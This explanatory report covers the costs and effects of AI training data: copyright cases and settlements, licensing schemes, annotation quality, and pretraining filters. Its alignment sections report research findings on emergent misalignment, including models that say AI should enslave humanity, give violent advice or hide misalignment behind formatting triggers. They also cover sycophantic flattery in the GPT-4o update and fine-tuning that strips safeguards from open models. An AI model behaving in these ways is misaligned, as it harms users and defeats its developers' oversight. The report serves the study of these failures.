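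In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that scanning lawfully bought books and training on them were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* calls the ruling a template for distinguishing developers who obtain books legally from those who rely on piracy.

Anthropic therefore faced a trial over how it had obtained the books. American law sets damages for each work, normally between $750 and $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works in the case, damages could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion in August 2025.

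Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a work, four times the $750 minimum. The settlement covers only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Those works are equal in number to about 7% of the seven million pirated copies, many of which were duplicates, foreign editions or unregistered books. The $1.5 billion comes to about $214 for each pirated copy.

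Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to $101.56 million from the $187.5 million they had requested, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement, but payments have begun.

The first payments from the Bartz v Anthropic settlement went out in the week of November 23, 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) gives the amount as $2,203.56 a book. The settlement site describes this as about 70% of the award, which implies a total of roughly $3,150 a book. The remaining 30% or so depends on Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which Silicon Canals says was due in September 2027. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November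 brought that deadline forward to within 30 days of the listing. By default, the author and publisher of a traditionally published book each get half of the award.

### Three prices for one novel

Suppose a developer wants to train on a 70,000-word novel, and that a paperback costs $15 and scanning it costs $5. The last column multiplies each price by the number of works in the settlement, as if each were 70,000 words long.

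| Basis of the price | One novel | Per thousand words | 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning a copy | $20 | $0.29 | $9.6 million |
| Replacement cost, at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | $150 | $2.14 | $72 million |
| Settlement | About $3,000 | $43 | $1.5 billion |

The settlement cost Anthropic about 150 times as much as lawful copies would have. But it is a poor guide to the price of a licence. The amount depended on the risk of losing at trial, not on how useful the text was, and a short picture book earns the same payment as a thousand-page history.

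Anthropic also got less than a licensee would. It has to destroy the pirated files, and authors can still sue over any copying done after August 25, 2025, or over Claude's outputs. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic told the court that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it has sold. If so, it paid $1.5 billion over files that it didn't use to train those models.

Microsoft's $5,000 per book is more than the settlement's payment per book, even though Microsoft's licence lasts only three years. But HarperCollins and Microsoft could choose the titles, whereas the settlement covers whatever registered books the pirate libraries contained, so a licence for an average book in the settlement might cost much less than $5,000.

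### What American courts have decided

The settlement creates no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out, so the legal question remains open. American judges weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" purpose, one that makes something new from the work, helps the defendant. Judges have disagreed most about the effect on the market.

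Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, in a case brought by the novelist Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors. He found Meta's use of their books highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Chhabria suggested that other authors might win by showing that a flood of machine-written books would reduce their sales, a theory lawyers call market dilution. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write creates competition. The plaintiffs asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

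The only appeals court to have ruled so far decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, sold a legal search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, many based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. The trial judge found 2,243 headnotes so clearly copied that no jury could disagree. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit on September 29 that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and wanted to compete with it directly.

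That ruling doesn't decide the chatbot cases. ROSS's program found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing itself. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than the books and articles in other lawsuits. But lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in those lawsuits soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

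The legal question that matters most for prices is whether an unpaid licence fee counts as a market harm. In 2025 the trial judge in the ROSS case ruled that it does, counting damage to Thomson Reuters' right to sell its headnotes as training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles the author to charge one. Each new licence slightly weakens their objection because it is evidence that some developers are willing to pay, so a developer that buys one may help publishers argue that it needs to buy more.

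The US Copyright Office partly sided with authors in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It accepted the theory of market dilution and said that lost licence fees can count where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. It also advised the government to let voluntary licensing grow before intervening. Courts can consider the report but don't have to follow it.

The largest pending case, The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, is awaiting a ruling on fair use. The Justice Department supports the developers, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the judge agrees with Wikimedia, developers would have to license live articles but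 could train on old ones for free.

A loss in court could cost $8.1 billion, at $750 for each of 10.8 million works. The award could be far smaller, since the law counts a compilation as a single work and a court may treat each issue of a newspaper as a compilation. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its share prospectus, that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training.

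### The European opt-out

The European Union has a more explicit rule. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to text copy it for data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online text, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. The Act's preamble applies this requirement to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

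Developers can therefore use text without a rights reservation for free, apart from the cost of access. If the rights are reserved, they have to negotiate a price or leave the text out. Reserving rights costs a publisher almost nothing, so the amount of free text may shrink. Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, changed its robots.txt file in May 2026 to refuse all crawlers by default, and now approves more than 60 individually.

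The table shows what each rule would mean for a developer's costs.

| Rule | What the developer has to pay for |
|---|---|
| Bartz: training on bought books is fair use | One lawful copy of each book |
| Kadrey: training is fair use unless authors prove market harm | A lawful copy, plus the risk of a better-prepared lawsuit |
| ROSS: copying to build a direct competitor is not fair use | A licence from the competitor, who can refuse |
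| Wikimedia's position in the Times case | Articles that the chatbot reproduces, but not training |
| A full win for The Times | Licences or damages for training and for display |
| EU opt-out | Licences for reserved text only |

The 482,460 books in the settlement would cost about $10 million under the first rule and about $2.4 billion if all of them had to be licensed at HarperCollins's price. Yet they contain only about 45 billion tokens, or 0.3% as much text as DeepSeek-V3's corpus.

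### Charging crawlers by the page

Most websites are too small to negotiate a contract, so some companies have begun selling access automatically. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and introduced a system for charging crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, the server can reply with a price, which the crawler's owner can accept or decline.

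Blocking may have pushed developers towards paying. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High* counts 10 reported licensing deals before Cloudflare's change and 22 afterwards. But Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* shows that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also entered the market in 2025. They may have had reasons other than blocking.

Even a low fee per page could make text cost far more than computing in pretraining. At one cent a page, Chan's crawl of a billion pages would have cost $10 million instead of $462. If each page yields about 78 usable tokens, as in FineWeb, the text would cost $128,000 per billion tokens, or 340 times what DeepSeek spent on computing per billion tokens. The fee would have to fall to about three thousandths of a cent per page to equal the computing cost.

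A fee of one cent per page makes more sense for a chatbot that looks things up while answering. Reading five pages would add five cents to the cost of an answer, and a publisher could collect the fee many times for a popular article. The fee also has to be hard to avoid. In November 2026 The New York Times and three other newspapers sued Brave, a browser and search company, alleging that it scrapes news articles and sells them to AI developers.

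### Marketplaces and collective licences

In a marketplace, many publishers offer text on standard terms and developers pay for what they use. Microsoft runs one, with People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith) among the sellers. Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* contrasts this with OpenAI's approach, which seems to be one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. A regional newspaper has a much better chance of selling through a marketplace than of becoming OpenAI's one partner in a country.

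Under a collective licence, an organisation negotiates for all its members. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade group with about 2,200 members, signed one in March 2026 with Bria, a company that supplies licensed content to corporate AI systems. Members choose whether to join. Bria gives publishers half the revenue, divided according to how often customers use their articles. ProRata, which runs an AI answer engine, also shares half its revenue with publishers.

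The payments may be small. If Bria made $10 million a year from the scheme and all 2,200 members joined, the average publisher would receive about $2,300. According to the newsletter A Media Operator, quoted in Media Minute, no single platform is likely to bring in meaningful revenue, but payments from several might add up.

### Why small authors rarely get paid

To license a text, someone has to find the author, confirm who owns the rights, agree on a price and send the money. These transaction costs hardly depend on the length of the text.

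The Anthropic settlement shows how high administrative and legal costs can be. The administrator gathered addresses from authors' groups, commercial databases and more than 170 publishers, and sent notices to almost 595,000 possible claimants. A special master, a neutral official appointed by the court, settles ownership disputes. The court estimated in its order that administration would cost $15 million, or about $31 per listed work. Lawyers' fees add another $211 per work.

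An administrative cost of $31 is only 1% of a $3,000 payment, but it is a fifth of the novel's $150 replacement cost and more than the $20 it takes to buy and scan a copy. The shortest text worth paying for is

minimum length = transaction cost / price per word

At $2.14 per thousand words, the fee covers the $31 only for texts longer than about 14,500 words. An 800-word blog post would earn $1.71. Automated payment should cost much less than a court-supervised search for half a million owners, and a collective can make one payment for everything an author has written. But when a person claims an anonymous post, someone still has to confirm that they wrote it.

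Developers can avoid most of these costs by buying from a company that already controls many people's writing. Reddit's terms of service allow it to license what its users post, so Google has one seller to deal with, and the users receive nothing. Even if Reddit passed on all the money, a user who had written 100,000 words of comments would earn about $12 a year.

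## Does better feedback and example data make models better aligned?

Better data improves a model's behaviour, but most of the measured gain comes from removing bad examples, covering missing cases and asking the right people. Buying more of the same data adds little. Paying for human judgment can make a model worse, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. "Quality" and "aligned" have several meanings in the experiments behind these findings, and these need to be distinguished first.

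### What counts as quality, and what counts as aligned

Data can be good because it is correct, as when the advice is sound or the code works. It can be consistent, meaning that annotators agree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Or it can fit what the developer wants the model to value. Data can easily have one of these properties without another. If ten annotators all prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, their labels are consistent but useless to a developer who wants honesty. Instructions for picking a lock can be correct, but a developer may want the model to withhold them.

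Developers disagree about how much annotator consistency matters. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators for agreement, but Anthropic's researchers did not screen theirs in 2022, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The researchers picked crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

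The choice of which annotators to include can change what a model learns to refuse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer annotation questions without holding a real opinion. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The result doesn't show which verdict was right.

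"Better aligned" is equally vague. It may mean that people prefer the model's answers, that the model refuses harmful requests, or that it behaves well in situations unlike its training. Most experiments measure preference, because having a judge compare two answers is cheap. Safety depends more on whether the model refuses harmful requests and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

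The best-known case for buying a little good data is the model LIMA. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) made it by fine-tuning a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from public forums: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. They wanted varied questions but answers in a uniform style, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. Commissioning 1,000 everyday demonstrations would cost $22,500 at the earlier estimate of $22.50 each.

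Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA beat Alpaca, a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples.

These results are less impressive than they first look. The workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. The researchers' own group wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the paper acknowledges that these writers had been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

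A separate set of experiments with a smaller model better isolates the effect of data quality. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each case, a model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one trained on unfiltered answers. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples brought no further improvement. However, ChatGPT graded the models' responses, and only for helpfulness.

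Zhou and colleagues explain their results with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

LIMA's safety record suggests that alignment involves more than style. Only 13 of its training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended a drug. It did worst when the malicious intent was implicit.

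LIMA was also weak at conversation, because none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. A few hundred carefully written refusals might have improved its safety as cheaply, but the paper didn't test this.

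### Changing the annotators but not the amount

LIMA's examples differed from Alpaca's in source and style as well as number. A cleaner test keeps the amount of data fixed and changes only who supplies it or how much weight each person gets. Such tests are scarce. A developer deciding whether to pay lawyers $400 an hour would especially benefit from a comparison of models trained on equal numbers of judgments from experts and from crowd workers, but published examples are hard to find.

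In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. They then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting social groups. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised scores for emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White rather than Black participants' ratings raised them by 4.6.

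These effects are small, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Its scores for toxicity or emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators changes the model, but it doesn't show which annotators are better.

The same study gives evidence on paying more than one person to rate each answer. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on 85% of them. The table shows how much each way of combining their ratings reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

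| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The first rater's only | 14.6 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| Average | 22.9 |
| Every rating, kept separate | 24.2 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

The top three rows use roughly one label per answer, so they have similar amounts of training data. Majority voting lost most of the benefit of paying three people instead of one. Averaging kept that benefit, presumably because an average still reflects a single rater's objection. The bottom row is not a fair comparison, since requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the answers to train on.

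Other researchers treat disagreement as a sign of careless work. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method for estimating how reliable each annotator is and giving unreliable annotators less weight. On the same human-labelled dataset, the method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 39.3% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of which answers a judge prefers. It raised a Mistral model's win rate from 26.4% to 28.8%. The developer doesn't need to buy extra labels but does need a record of which annotator gave each one.

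The two approaches suit different questions. Discounting careless workers helps when annotators disagree about whether a translation is accurate, because someone is probably wrong. But if they disagree about whether a joke is demeaning, the dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. The tests also measured different outcomes, since AlpacaEval measures which answers are preferred, while Ali and colleagues looked at whether answers were less toxic.

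*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the result of direct preference optimisation depends mostly on the quality of the preferred answer, and much less on the quality of the rejected one. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on excellent preferred answers rather than on better rejected ones.

### Emergent misalignment

An experiment with bad examples gives the clearest evidence that a small amount of data can have a large effect. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, according to Nature Asia. The code in the example answers had security holes that nobody had asked for, and the assistant gave no warning about them.

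The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. When asked for philosophical reflections, it said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity, and at other times it offered harmful or violent advice. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, about 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

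Two control datasets help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also recounts. Faulty code alone doesn't explain it either, because the teaching examples contained equally faulty code. The effect seems to depend on what an example implies about the assistant, which is being helpful when it gives a teacher the flawed code they requested, but not when it gives flawed code to a user without warning.

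*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect outside code, in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a buyer who relies on quick inspections could miss the more harmful examples. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure.

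An even smaller set of bad examples can misalign a model fine-tuned on nothing else. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. A random 5% of the set, or 295 examples, had about the same effect, but 1% did not. At $22.50 each, 295 demonstrations would cost about $6,600.

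Some of the examples caused far more misalignment than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each one's influence by how closely its effect on the model's weights matched the changes that produce misaligned answers. When they retrained the model to check these estimates, different selections of 5% of the examples produced misalignment rates from 20% to 60%. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate from 45% to 40%, but removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

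A standard safety classifier marked all the advice as harmful but was worse at picking out the most damaging examples. Those examples also differed from model to model, so a vendor can't make one list of them for all its customers.

### How much good data repairs the damage

Wang and colleagues found that repairing a misaligned model could take very few examples. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, which used about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to programming. At the price of everyday demonstrations, 120 examples would cost $2,700.

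Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that retraining a misaligned model on good data can leave some of the misalignment hidden. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then looked almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its earlier training, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often. That rate was still only 0.41%, so the good data had removed most of the problem, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

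Diluting bad data with good data left a much larger problem, which appeared mainly when prompts resembled the bad data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training set and good conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% with the request for Python formatting. In another experiment, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes that contained poison and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

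One of the original control datasets, insecure code that users had requested for teaching, can also cause misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time if the question came with similar talk of preparing a class. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without such talk.

A developer can also add good examples during the original training instead of afterwards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that randomly chosen good examples helped only moderately and made some answers incoherent. Choosing examples that were likely under an aligned model and unlikely under deliberately misaligned models worked better. The extra cost grows in proportion to the number of examples added. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent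 Misalignment* (2026) notes that a training set in which a third of the examples are protective is 50% larger. A developer who buys 6,000 demonstrations at $22.50 each would therefore need 3,000 more, at a cost of $67,500.

Checking the original data looks like the better investment. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize verifying the data they use near the end of training. Spot-checking a random few percent of a delivery would show roughly how much of it was bad, but would leave nearly all the bad items in place. However, most of these experiments used deliberately bad synthetic data, on small models or through brief fine-tuning, so they show how sensitive a model can be but don't measure how often purchased data causes such harm in practice.

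### People reward flattery

A dataset without mistakes can still train a model to behave in unwanted ways. For example, human preference data can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness comparisons in a public dataset from Anthropic. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and tested which ones predicted the human's choice. People favoured truthful answers, but matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of their choice.

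More recent evidence suggests that the bias is weaker than this implies and depends on who judges the answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

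| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The right-hand column matters most for alignment. In cases like a user claiming that it was fine to read a partner's messages, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly preferred to be told they were right, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This may be partly because visitors judged answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

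Hiring more annotators of the same kind would measure their preference for agreement more precisely but would not remove this bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend two steps that cost money but don't require a larger dataset: recruiting more representative annotators and checking, before training, whether the data rewards agreement in cases that call for correction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

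A 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company gives too much weight to free feedback. OpenAI released the update on April 25, and it made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

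Before the release, OpenAI had better information than the ratings, because some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the numbers look good.

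The incident shows that cheap data can do harm if it displaces a better signal, and that paying for expert judgment doesn't help if the company overrules it. It isn't a clean comparison of free and paid feedback, though, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of its primary signal came from paid annotators, and changes to the model's memory and its use of fresh data may have contributed.

User ratings can still be useful if a developer filters them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones choose nearly at random, so a developer can identify the careless users and discard their votes. This would not filter out attentive users who sincerely prefer flattering answers.

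### What additional spending buys

How a developer divides a data budget can matter more than its size. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments with different mixtures of demonstrations and preference comparisons. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, spending most of the money on comparisons worked better, as long as the model was trained on some demonstrations first. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

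Raghavendra and colleagues compared the datasets by number of examples rather than by cost. At $22.50 per demonstration and $3.75 per comparison, the smaller set would cost about $42,000 and the larger one about $356,000. The better mixture would give the same performance for about an eighth of the price.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small, carefully chosen set did not improve reward models, the models that score answers during RLHF. Adding more curated comparisons kept improving them. How soon extra data stops helping therefore depends heavily on its quality. The 12 million comparisons came free from public sources, but at $3.75 each they would have cost $45 million. A better reward model does not guarantee a better-behaved assistant, however.

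The results from Ali and colleagues allow a rough estimate of returns on toxicity, a measure closer to safety. If each rating cost $3.75, one rating for each of the 1,761 answers would cost $6,600 and reduce toxicity by 14.6 points, or 2.2 points per $1,000. The remaining 3,714 ratings would cost another $13,900 and reduce it by a further 9.6 points, or 0.7 points per $1,000, less than a third as much. The later ratings might still be worth buying, but the study doesn't show whether spending the same money on new answers would have reduced toxicity more.

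No published study appears to have measured alignment gained per dollar directly. Raghavendra and colleagues come closest, but they tested helpfulness and skills, not refusals or behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A proper test would involve buying several grades of data at recorded prices, training copies of the same model on different amounts of each, and checking for bad behaviour both on ordinary questions and on questions that resemble the training data. Developers already run ablations to decide which vendors to keep, so some may have part of the answer in private records.

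## Does filtering the pretraining text make models safer?

Removing text before pretraining can keep specific dangerous knowledge out of a model, and it costs little. It is much less effective at changing how a model behaves. In the experiments on behaviour, adding or rewriting text worked better than removing it, and in one, including some toxic text made the model easier to correct later.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) was an early attempt to shape behaviour during pretraining. It kept the bad text, scored passages by how well they fitted human preferences, and trained models on the text together with its score. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025), the resulting models, which had only about 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models corrected by fine-tuning.

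### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe their filter in unusual detail. They wanted a model that knew little of the biology that might help someone make a weapon, and they built the filter in stages:

1. They started from an existing collection of 24,453 biology papers that experts had linked to such weapons, and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.
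2. A language model picked technical terms out of the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 of them as a blocklist. The filter flags any document that contains two or more. About 92% of documents pass this keyword screen and stay in the corpus.
3. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on labelled examples, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it is hazardous.
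4. The filter removes documents above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.0105, it removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. At 0.5 it removed 2%.
5. Other text fills the gap, so the model trains on as many tokens as before.

A developer can also rewrite or redact a bad passage instead of deleting the whole document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove sexual content and scrub personal information, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

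O'Brien and colleagues' keyword blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so filtering with it alone would delete many harmless medical pages. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that filtering by lists of banned words and websites can discard a large amount of data.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 10,000 of the one million documents in a corpus are hazardous. The keyword screen flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The classifier then rejects 95% of the flagged hazardous documents and 10% of the flagged harmless ones.

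| | Keywords only | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 9,800 | 9,310 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 200 | 690 |
| Harmless documents removed | 79,200 | 7,920 |
| Documents the classifier reads | 0 | 89,000 |

The screen wrongly flags only 8% of harmless documents, but harmless documents are so common that they make up 89% of what it flags. The classifier restores 71,280 of them but also lets another 490 hazardous documents through. That is a good tradeoff if the aim is to reduce swearing, but perhaps a bad one if a single document could teach the model something dangerous.

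O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their filter added at most 0.83% to the computing operations needed for training. About 70% of that was for preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat for a larger corpus. Measured in GPU hours, the filter added 18%, presumably because it used the chips far less efficiently than training did. Filtering took 2,880 GPU hours, or about a day and a half on 80 H100s, and one training run took about 15,600.

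At $2 an hour, the filtering cost $5,760, or about $10 per billion tokens, compared with 80 cents per billion for FineWeb's simpler classifier. The cost of filtering depends on the length of the corpus, while the cost of training also rises with the size of the model. Filtering DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at the same rate as the $5,760 run would have cost about $155,000, or 2.8% of the cost of training the model.

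### Removing dangerous knowledge

To test the filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They measured hazardous knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves but cover weapons-related topics such as virology. One version of the test lists four possible answers in the prompt. A harder version presents each answer separately, and the researchers check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

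| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Hazard test, answers shown | Hazard test, answers hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in midtraining | 8.4% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, filtering lowered the models' scores to the level of guessing. Scores on tests of general ability fell by half a point in one case and rose by almost two in the other, so those tests show no sign of a performance tax. However, they would not show whether a model had become less useful to a virologist.

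The greater benefit is that filtering is harder to undo than safeguards added in post-training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and a few hundred training steps are usually enough to remove those safeguards. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the hazardous papers. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on than getting enough computing power.

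A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the prompt included the summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

### When filtering makes behaviour worse

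Maini and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests, but filtering alone had the opposite effect. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. All the models then received ordinary safety training and a little training on school mathematics. Harmless extra training like this often weakens a model's refusals. From the third row on, each row of the table adds something to the row above.

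| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing requests based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons drawn from the same material | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags on unsafe text | About 8% |

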